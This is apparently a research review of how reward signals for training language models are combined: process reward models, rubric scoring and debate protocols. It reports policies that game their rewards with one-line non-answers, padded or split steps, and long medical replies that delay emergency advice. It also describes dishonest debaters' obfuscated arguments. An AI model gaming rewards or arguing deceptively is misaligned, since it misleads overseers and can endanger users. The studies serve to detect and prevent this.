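The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

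| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8 |
| Product of PRM scores only | 10.0 |
| Final answers, with the product of PRM scores when every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit on every question | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The restriction matters more than the way of combining scores, since adding it took the product from failing badly to a small improvement. The improvement over final answers alone is modest, averaging 3.0 percentage points. The paper reports about 20%, which is an average of relative gains. Most of the gain comes from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 1.6 points.

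In a test on hard problems, VeriGate also reduced reward hacking compared with a policy trained on the product of PRM scores. Both were right less than 2% of the time, but the PRM used in training gave the product-trained policy an average score of 0.51, while a different PRM gave it only 0.03. VeriGate's scores from the two PRMs were much closer, at 0.20 and 0.14.

VeriGate often has to use the last resort. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got no answer right on 46% of the prompts in one training set and 83% in a harder one. On those questions, VeriGate still adds up step scores. Suppose one wrong answer has two steps and another has four, and the PRM gives every step 0.9. The credits are 1.8 and 0.9 in the short answer and 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 in the long one, with an average of 1.95. Only the first two steps of the long answer are above average, so training favours the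 longer answer even though its steps are no better. The paper proves that the method is unaffected if a policy shifts or rescales all the credits for a question equally, but adding steps to one answer doesn't change all the credits equally.

Known answers also helped in PURE, which used the opposite mixture of mostly PRM scores and a few known answers.

### Whole-text judges on MontageLie

Most questions people ask have no answer a program can check, so in practice a model has to read the whole answer and assign the reward. MontageLie, the benchmark of summaries that tell true events in a misleading order, tests whether such a model can detect problems in how the parts fit together. Zheng and colleagues gave various models the source text and a summary and asked for a single consistency score.

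The best judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached an AUC-ROC of 64.23, well above FActScore's near-chance result with the same model. It did better on the easy lies (68.77) than on the extreme ones (58.57), which suggests that its scores depended on the order. Summaries rewritten with devices such as flashbacks got much the same scores as the originals, so the judges weren't simply penalizing unusual storytelling. Within the Qwen3 family, AUC-ROC rose from 50.90 with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.49 with 32 billion.

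A judge that reads the whole answer can therefore detect a fault that a checker of isolated events can't, but these judges did so unreliably. If GPT-4o-mini's score were used as a reward, it would fail to favour an accurate summary over a false one in more than a third of comparisons. Current models would probably do better, though omissions may be harder to detect, since the whole-note judges that Fox and colleagues tested mostly missed them.

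Whole-answer judges can also reward length. When DeepSeek trained a model to score the helpfulness of R1's replies, it kept the preferred and rejected replies in the training data similar in length so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. DeepSeek used rewards from such models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

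### Answers too large to judge whole

Some answers, such as a long technical argument or a major change to a complex program, are too large for a judge to assess as a whole. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way to reward such answers without the judge reading them in full. One AI system gives an answer and splits its argument into a few subclaims. An opponent picks one to challenge, the first system splits that one further, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a human to judge. That judgment decides the reward for the whole answer. This works if an honest opponent can always steer the debate towards the flaw.

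Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as debaters and judges. Early on, dishonest debaters made arguments in which every subclaim was true but the overall implication was misleading. The honest debater had to challenge one subclaim, and none was false. The solution was to add the question of which answer is better given everything said in the round, so that the honest debater could challenge the implication. Answering that question requires judging the claims as a whole, though there are only a few of them.

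They found no solution for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an argument into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, so that neither side can tell which. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, but nobody knows which two. Suppose a debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this claim into "there are none below X" and "there are none above X". The opponent can run a quick test proving that the number has factors, but can't say which half of the argument is false without finding one. Splitting the halves further doesn't help, because almost every small range of numbers contains no factor.

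Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why its own proof is easier to check. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, since they could build such arguments for every one they studied. To build one, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so the two kinds of argument look much the same to the judge.

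Scoring each step also fails to distinguish a flawed argument from a sound one. If one of 1,000 steps is false and nobody can tell which, every step gets a score of 0.999, much like the claims about lottery tickets. The steps of a sound argument get the same scores if they look equally plausible. Checking ten steps at random finds the false one 1% of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into q subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a human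 judgment replaces the estimate.

The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of an inconsistency between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probabilities it later gives for the parts of that claim. The reward grows with the size of the inconsistency. Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one is false, and neither side can identify which. The estimator can predict that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the one, which is consistent with rejecting the conclusion. If the prover challenges a subclaim, it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover can't earn much by hiding a flaw that it can't locate.

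The estimator can do this because it scores the subclaims jointly. As in the lottery, separate probabilities would not be enough.

The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win if two assumptions hold. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim that could come up, and its argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong,

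probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. Reversing the majority means overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. So if each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is certain to change in the worst case, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof that needs all q of its steps, each step could have a 1/q chance of being wrong, with exactly one wrong every time. The conclusion would then always fail and ρ would equal q, so a long proof is very unstable.

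With d rounds of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A dishonest prover can expect at most that amount times its chance of being right, plus a small error. This limit holds even when the dishonest prover's argument is unstable. To achieve this, the protocol also rejects correct but unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell the two apart, so their problem remains open for correct but unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

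The guarantee also has practical limits. The ratio of the estimator's computation to the prover's grows roughly as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each claim can have only a few parts. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so training would have to find one some other way. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

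## Does another way of combining scores stop reward hacking or change its form?

The four views first disagree about the rule that combines the scores. If adding the scores causes reward hacking, a different rule should stop it. In experiments so far, policies have usually exploited the new rule too, but their answers differed from one rule to the next. It is hard to say how much of that difference comes from the rule, because researchers have rarely changed only the rule.

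### Two process reward models, two kinds of hacked answer

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, against two PRMs, with no reward for correct answers. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

The team chose a rule for combining step scores based on what each PRM had learned to predict. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the team used its score for the last step as the reward. They used the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained to find the first mistake.

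With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. That policy wrote the same line every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Both behaviors make sense under their scoring rules. When only the last step counts, a mistake in step 3 lowers the reward only if it lowers the PRM's score at the end. Stopping after one line probably wouldn't earn a high reward, since the chance of success on a hard problem looks low until most of the work is done. The policy earns more by writing a long text that resembles a successful solution.

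When the reward is the minimum of the step scores, one bad step is enough to make it low. A policy that solves almost no AIME problems makes a mistake in nearly every real attempt, so those attempts earn little, while a line with no mathematics contains no mistake and can earn 1.0. Once every answer in a group is that line, the rewards are all equal and give GRPO no learning signal.

Tests on existing solutions, with a larger Skywork PRM, support the same conclusion. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted a false assumption into the reasoning, the Qwen PRM's minimum step score fell by 0.78 on average, while the Skywork PRM's last-step score fell by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen score by only 0.07, which may help explain why that PRM gave a high score to a line that would suit any question.

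Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork policy had learned by having its answers to 2025 AIME problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the trained policy's answers after rephrasing. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In the tests on existing solutions, rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the drop is probably not a general effect of rewording. The team attributes the 43% to style and the rest to content. The rest isn't necessarily better reasoning, though, because rephrasing keeps a solution's layout and number of steps, and a policy could gain reward from those too.

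The two runs don't isolate the effect of the combining rule, because the PRM also changed. The two PRMs predict different things, and one has almost five times as many parameters as the other. For a single-step answer, the minimum, mean, product and last-step score are all equal, so if the Qwen PRM gives the announcement 1.0, the announcement gets a perfect score under all four rules. The minimum makes it hard for a longer answer to score as well, but under the last-step rule the policy might also have written a long, faulty solution and ended with a safe sentence.

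### Runs that hold more of the setup constant

*VeriGate* includes a run with the same Qwen PRM and policy model, but with the product of the step scores as the reward and a different set of mathematics problems. The PRM's reward rose quickly while accuracy stayed nearly flat. The policy wrote wordy solutions in numbered steps, with wrong answers and overused stock words, rather than falling back on a single line.

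The formulas don't explain this difference. A product penalizes extra steps at least as strongly as a minimum does, so both rules favour the one-line answer. The product-trained policy averaged 0.51 on the PRM's scale, about half of what the announcement scored in the other study, so it may not have found the higher-scoring trick. The choice of problems may also matter. According to *VeriGate*, the product of this PRM's scores separates right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions score low.

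The policy's size may matter too. Trained on the product alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell far behind one trained on final answers. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the same PRM and the same rule fell only slightly behind, averaging 40.9% across the six benchmarks, compared with 42.0% when trained on final answers.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison of the sum and the minimum comes closest to a controlled test because it used the same PRM and policy for both. The minimum delayed the collapse and changed what the policy wrote at the end, but the sum's larger totals could explain part of the difference.

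Gadetsky and colleagues instead kept the minimum as the rule for combining scores and changed the PRM. The policies then hacked the reward in different ways, so changing the PRM can alter the form of the hacking as much as changing the rule can.

An earlier study, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023), tested a wider range of rules. It trained OPT-1.3B, a weak model by today's standards, with one PRM and the mean, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores. On grade-school word problems, the maximum gave the best accuracy, a third higher than before reinforcement learning. The product also helped, while the mean and the minimum made the policy clearly worse. On harder competition problems, all four rules lowered accuracy.

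It is odd that taking the maximum worked, because that rule ignores every mistake as long as one step scores well. The result may not mean much, since the policy was poor at mathematics throughout, and the batch sizes and some learning rates differed between runs. Pan and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of final answers, so their results can't show whether the four policies exploited the PRM in different ways.

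### Padding a solution when the reward is an average

Stress tests can measure how much a policy could gain from a trick before any policy has learned it. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 mathematics solutions in three ways that should leave their correctness unchanged. They inserted restatements such as "Let me restate what we have so far", moved steps that didn't depend on each other, or added words like "clearly". They scored the original and altered solutions with five PRMs, always averaging the step scores.

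The restatements raise a solution's mean score only if the PRM scores them above the current mean, so a weak solution's score is the easiest to raise.

The table shows the percentage of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth of its original value.

| PRM | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
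| Math-Shepherd | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The PRMs differ greatly under the same rule. RLHFlow's scores hardly tracked correctness to begin with (a correlation of 0.10, against 0.43 for the Qwen PRM), so its low figures aren't a sign of quality. The threshold for the attack is also low, because a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts, and the team had deliberately put errors into half of the generated solutions.

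The reordering column is the most relevant to the choice of rule. If every step kept its score when it moved, the mean, sum, minimum and product would all stay the same. The scores rose because the PRM gave the same step a different score in a different place, so switching among those four rules would not remove the cause.

A minimum or a product would block the direct gain from padding an answer with restatements. Padding could still raise the score indirectly, because the PRM's input for later steps includes the restatements, which may increase those steps' scores.

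Shihab and colleagues trained no policy, so their figures show which tricks are available, not which ones a policy would learn. At least one trick of this kind, step-splitting, does appear during training in *ScalePRM*.

### Choosing among finished solutions

When a developer uses a PRM only to pick the best of several finished solutions, the rule for combining scores matters much less. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three rules, using 11 PRMs to choose among eight solutions per problem. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the best and worst rules were less than two percentage points apart for nine of the PRMs and about four points apart for the other two.

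They argue that the right way to combine step scores depends on how the PRM was trained. Some PRMs learn from human or model verdicts on each step. Others learn from automatic labels based on sampled continuations, so their scores forecast whether the final result will be correct. Suppose four steps each score 0.8. If these are separate chances that each step is correct, the chance that all four are correct is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If they are four forecasts of the same final result, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty four times, and the best estimate is the last forecast, 0.8.

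Four of the 11 PRMs show the pattern. The figures are average accuracy in percent, and a majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2.

| PRM | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 7B | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen base model, automatic labels | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Same base model, human labels | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in training data. Between them, the best rule switches from the last step to the minimum. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already found that the last-step score does poorly for PRMs trained on human labels and better for those trained on automatic labels.

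This pattern did not hold when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions. The last-step score then became the worst of the three rules for the Skywork PRM, at 67.7% against 69.2% for the product. The minimum and last-step rules also often give the same score, because for several PRMs, including Skywork, the final step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules for combining scores in selection. The mean did best by a small margin, the minimum also did well, and the maximum did poorly. The maximum did well in one of Pan and colleagues' training tests, which is another reason not to assume that a rule will perform the same in training as in selection.

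The choice of PRM doesn't carry over reliably from picking solutions to training either. In a test by Gadetsky and colleagues, two of their PRMs had average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1% at picking the best of eight solutions. But when used as training rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first soon led to collapse and the second did not. The eight solutions came from a model that had never trained against either PRM, so they contained little that was tailored to exploit a PRM's errors.

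### The rules and the behavior that followed

The table covers the training runs and, for the mean, the stress test. The second column follows from the formulas, and the third describes what happened.

| Rule | What it pays for | Behavior observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | More steps with positive scores | Empty and repeated steps | Gao and colleagues |
| Sum | More steps with positive scores | Plans that never reach a calculation | Cheng and colleagues |
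| Mean | Steps that score above the average | Easy operations split into many steps | *ScalePRM* |
| Mean | Steps that score above the average | Restatements raised many scores (no training) | Shihab and colleagues |
| Minimum | Having no weak step, so few steps | One line announcing a solution | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Minimum | Having no weak step, so few steps | "Thank you." or an empty reply | Cheng and colleagues |
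| Minimum | Having no weak step, so few steps | One opening step, or a whole solution in one step, depending on the PRM | Gadetsky and colleagues |
| Product | Few steps, all scored near 1 | Long, orderly, wrong solutions | *VeriGate* |
| Last step | An ending that looks successful | Elaborate, flawed solutions | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Maximum | One step with a high score | Better accuracy on easy problems, worse on hard ones | Pan and colleagues |

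Most of the rows fit their formulas. The sum and the mean led to extra steps, and the minimum led to very short answers or very few steps. The product is the clear exception. But nearly every row also differs in its PRM, policy or problems, so the fit could be partly chance.

To settle the question, a team would need to train the same policy several times under each rule, using the same PRM and problems and changing nothing else. It would scale the rewards to the same range, so that the sum doesn't have a stronger effect merely because its values are larger, and fix in advance how the software splits an answer into steps. Besides accuracy, it would record the length of the answers, the amount of repetition and the share of answers that contain no mathematics.

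Two runs, one using the Qwen PRM's last-step score and the other using the Skywork PRM's minimum step score, would help separate the effect of the PRM from that of the rule for combining scores. If the Qwen policy still wrote only its opening line, the PRM would be the more likely cause of that behavior. If it wrote long, faulty solutions instead, the more likely cause of the one-line answers would be the combining rule.

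## Is the harm in the adding or in the criteria?

Rubrics allow a cleaner test of the combining rule than step scores do, because the rubric sets the number of pieces and the policy can't split or merge them. In the most direct test so far, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of the criteria fixed, changed how a judge's verdicts became a reward, and scored the trained policies on physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

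Some answers get higher rubric scores but serve the user worse. The team blames compensation, in which meeting easy criteria makes up for missing an important one. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed the same problem on faults that their rubrics didn't cover.

### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The team trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 300 steps. Each medical question came with roughly 30 criteria, and the standard reward was their weighted sum. One model judged the answers during training, and a different one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the trained models. The team ran each method with three random seeds.

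It took two measurements on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Coverage is the score on a detailed checklist for each question. This score resembles the training reward and is the one researchers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

With the weighted sum, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the team repeated the 4B runs and saved intermediate versions, well over half of the drop in appropriateness had happened by step 50.

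The 4B model's answers had grown from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When another user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against wordy referrals that could distract the user from seeking care.

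The size of the drop depends heavily on the judge. It was 19 points instead of 28 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts agreed with physicians' almost as well as physicians' verdicts agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 scale), but it did worse on criteria about complex responses. The direction is more certain, because without any rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94%, respectively, of the medical pairs on which each reached a stable preference.

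### What the sum pays for

The team also tested the reward without any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a specific relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by 1.1, so neither the unnecessary test nor the deletion had an effect clearly larger than noise.

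If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key recommendation and names one extra item gains about 6 points. A small model often lacks the clinical reasoning to decide whether a patient needs an ambulance, but it can earn as much by reminding the patient to drink water, which takes almost no reasoning.

### Which changes restored appropriateness

The table shows the 4B results. The last column gives the share of the 28.1 lost points that each change recovered.

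| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 0% |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 4% |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | −2% |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting | 49.3 | 28.4 | 83% |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 32% |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 38% |

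Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved them. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't show that length is harmless. The team revised the weights by tripling those for critical criteria, removing those for duplicates and formatting, and penalizing needless tests.

A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model restored most of the appropriateness, but weaker penalties made little difference. The team attributes the recovery to the policy having almost stopped learning, though about a third of the coverage gain remained. Changing the evaluation judge to GPT-5.6-luna left the ranking of eleven models much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

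Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning worked best in medicine. The model imitated about 26,000 ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and its appropriateness reached 66.3, above the untrained model's. Its coverage was about 35. The rubrics could evidently help select good answers, as PRMs often can, even though training on the sum of the verdicts did damage. But imitation hurt performance in other subjects. The 8B model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by 12 points.

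The last two rows of the table are the main evidence against summing, because their criteria are worded exactly the same. At 8B, grouping recovered about a third of the loss, and the single score recovered more than half.

However, these runs changed the judging as well as the arithmetic, because both versions made the judge consider criteria together. In the grouped version, it gave one verdict per group and was instructed that all the group's criteria must hold. In the other, it read the whole list and gave a score from 1 to 10. The team could have isolated the effect of aggregation by multiplying the original separate verdicts within each group, but it didn't report such a run.

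### ProRubric

In the team's own method, ProRubric, a language model sorts each checklist before training into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. It also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause that voids the group under a stated condition, such as delaying urgent care.

Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it does not. For a criterion that describes a mistake, complying means avoiding the mistake. Group k has

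score Sₖ = the product of qᵢ over its criteria, weight Wₖ = the sum of |wᵢ| over its criteria,

and the reward for K groups is

R = (W₁S₁ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K).

Suppose the policy complies with criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other criteria. The expected value of Sₖ is then the product of the probabilities in the group. Since pᵢ appears in that product once, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at the rate

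(Wₖ / total weight) × (product of the other probabilities in group k).

With a weighted sum, the rate is wᵢ / total weight, whatever else the answer contains.

A rubric for the warfarin question might have five criteria, each with weight 1. Group A covers the danger, and group B covers the alternative painkiller. The last two columns show how fast the expected reward rises with each probability.

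| Criterion | Group | Probability | Rate under the sum | Rate with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | A | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Explains the bleeding risk | A | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Lists signs of internal bleeding | A | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Suggests paracetamol | B | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Warns about regular paracetamol use | B | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Within group A, the reward now favours the missing advice over the explanation the policy already gives. But the highest rates are in group B, which is nearly complete. A policy that perfects group B and never advises against ibuprofen still earns 0.4, because the reward adds the groups together.

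The team's published example has the same weakness. A user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups. The weights are 59 for recognizing the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails to treat the case as urgent but satisfies the other three groups earns 174/233, or about 0.75.

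Putting all the criteria into one group would prevent this, but strict groups give a weak signal when the policy rarely meets any of their criteria. If each criterion in group A had a probability of 0.1, the group's rate would be only 0.006. With one group per question, all eight answers in a set received the same reward about two thirds of the time, which gave GRPO no training signal. Appropriateness was about the same as with ProRubric, at 36.9, but coverage was lower, at 33.5.

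ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. Both scores were higher than the weighted sum's, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters. On 35 medical prompts, appending correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 41.4 points under the sum and by 48.8 under ProRubric, so ProRubric still rewarded long answers.

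In the tests before training, grouping reduced the reward for superficial additions much more than it raised the penalty for omission, which helps to explain the partial recovery. Naming an item changed the reward by +7.3 under the sum, −0.3 with the criteria grouped word for word, and +2.2 with ProRubric. Adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.8 with the word-for-word groups and 2.2 with ProRubric. Probably many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group, so they had no credit to lose.

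It is also unclear how much the rewriting and failure clauses contribute in medicine. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Giving partial credit within each group did about as well as ProRubric, so strict scoring isn't essential either. GPT-5.6-luna rated the policy trained on word-for-word groups slightly above the ProRubric policy, 22.4 to 20.3.

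### Science, dialogue and writing

The team repeated the comparison in other subjects, with 200 prompts in each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether an answer addressed the main request first, suited the user's situation, avoided repetition and unhelpful material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
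|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, giving one score for the whole checklist recovered about 70% to 80% of the loss, which supports the team's argument against summing. In science, neither the single score nor grouping the criteria word for word recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Rewriting the science criteria one by one while still summing their scores recovered only about 2 points. The larger gain seems to require both grouping and rewriting.

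The science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria per question and often required specific derivations. Merely naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, but adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised it by 10.8 points, so the policy could still gain by writing more.

Whether the science answers got worse overall is debatable. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in almost every pair with a stable preference, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighted those qualities differently.

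The results for writing are harder to reconcile with the team's explanation. There, adding unrequested material raised the sum by 18.9 points and hurt the verdict on repetition more than in any other subject. Yet training on the sum improved the writing. The team suggests that the policy may integrate new material into its writing instead of appending it, but leaves the question open.

### Gates for essential criteria

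A developer can stop an answer from making up for a missed emergency by giving it no reward at all. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this for a model that answers questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional and use the reward

R = g × (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ).

The gate g is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit, and 1 otherwise. A second gate removes the reward if the answer has faults such as repetition loops or mixed languages.

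In the car accident example, making the urgent referral essential would lower the reward for missing it from 0.75 to 0. Marking the advice against ibuprofen as essential would also reduce the reward for the incomplete and misleading warfarin answers to 0. But GRPO again gets no training signal when every sampled answer fails an essential criterion.

Yu and colleagues' method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with final-answer rewards, depending on the training data. The method also changes how models check the criteria and how it scales the scores, so this comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar veto, in which one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit from other criteria. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), a method for training safer agents, penalizes a whole dimension of behaviour when an agent breaks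 a non-negotiable rule, but it still adds the dimensions together.

The strictest gate makes every criterion essential. *AdvancedIF* (2025) tests this on instruction following. A policy rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for one rewarded for the share of criteria it met and 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards. The result favours strictness, but the benchmark's scoring also emphasizes meeting every criterion, so the strict reward more closely matched how the policies were scored.

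### Criteria that depend on other criteria

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* proposes a softer approach called GEAR. Before training, a language model draws a graph linking each criterion to the criteria it depends on. If a judge gives criterion i a score pᵢ, GEAR replaces it with

qᵢ = pᵢ × product over each prerequisite j of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ].

Here λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps when its prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the prerequisite holds. GEAR then takes the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

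Suppose "suggests a safer painkiller" scores 0.9 and its strong prerequisite, "advises against ibuprofen", scores 0.1. The adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A plain sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate would count 0.

The team trained two policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters on medical, writing and legal tasks. GEAR averaged 73.3, compared with 66.5 for the plain sum and about 64 for hard gates on the same graph. In a test on one of the policies, randomly rewiring the links did slightly worse than the plain sum, so merely reducing some of the credit didn't help.

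Hard gates can cancel valid credit when the judge is wrong about a prerequisite. This may explain why they did worse than the sum here, while ProRubric's strict groups did better. The hard gates combined separate verdicts from a small judge, whereas ProRubric's judge considered each group as a whole. But the two studies also used different models and linked the criteria differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

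GEAR also tested writing the prerequisites into the criteria while keeping the plain sum. This version averaged 70.2, achieving just over half of GEAR's gain. So a rubric's wording can express some of the dependencies that the aggregation would otherwise have to handle.

These averages come mostly from the benchmarks' own rubrics, and in the medical experiment that kind of score rose while the answers became less appropriate. People who compared 250 pairs of answers preferred GEAR to the plain sum in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they were judging how well the answers fit the rubric, not their medical accuracy. GEAR also can't represent mutually exclusive criteria, so it doesn't penalize a contradiction unless the rubric has a criterion against it.

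*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* has a related limitation. It proposes capping how much any one criterion can separate two answers, but its tests treat the answer that meets more criteria as the better one. An answer that meets two minor criteria but misses the key decision would therefore rank above one that gets only the key decision right.

### How much of the loss each explanation can claim

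The best test of the missing-criterion explanation is an extra run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The team gave every checklist one more criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Its weight was the average weight of a ProRubric group, far more than an ordinary criterion gets. Under the plain sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, and coverage didn't fall.

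The comparison with grouping depends on the judge. For each judge, the table gives the points lost under the sum and the share of those points that each change recovered.

| Judge | Points lost | Same criteria, grouped | Same criteria, one score | Plain sum, one criterion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.1 | 32% | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 19.3 | 41% | 37% | 19% |
| Doubao-lite | 8.2 | 50% | 98% | 32% |

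Changing the aggregation recovered more than adding the criterion, according to all three judges, though only slightly more according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Doubao-lite's 98% is the least reliable figure because that judge measured a small loss and comes from the same family as the training judge.

Adding the criterion raised the single score from 36.7 to 44.1 and ProRubric from 36.8 to 43.1, as graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Together, the two remedies recovered 61% to 64% of the original loss, nearly the sum of their separate effects. On these figures, the aggregation accounts for about a third of the medical loss and the missing criterion for slightly less.

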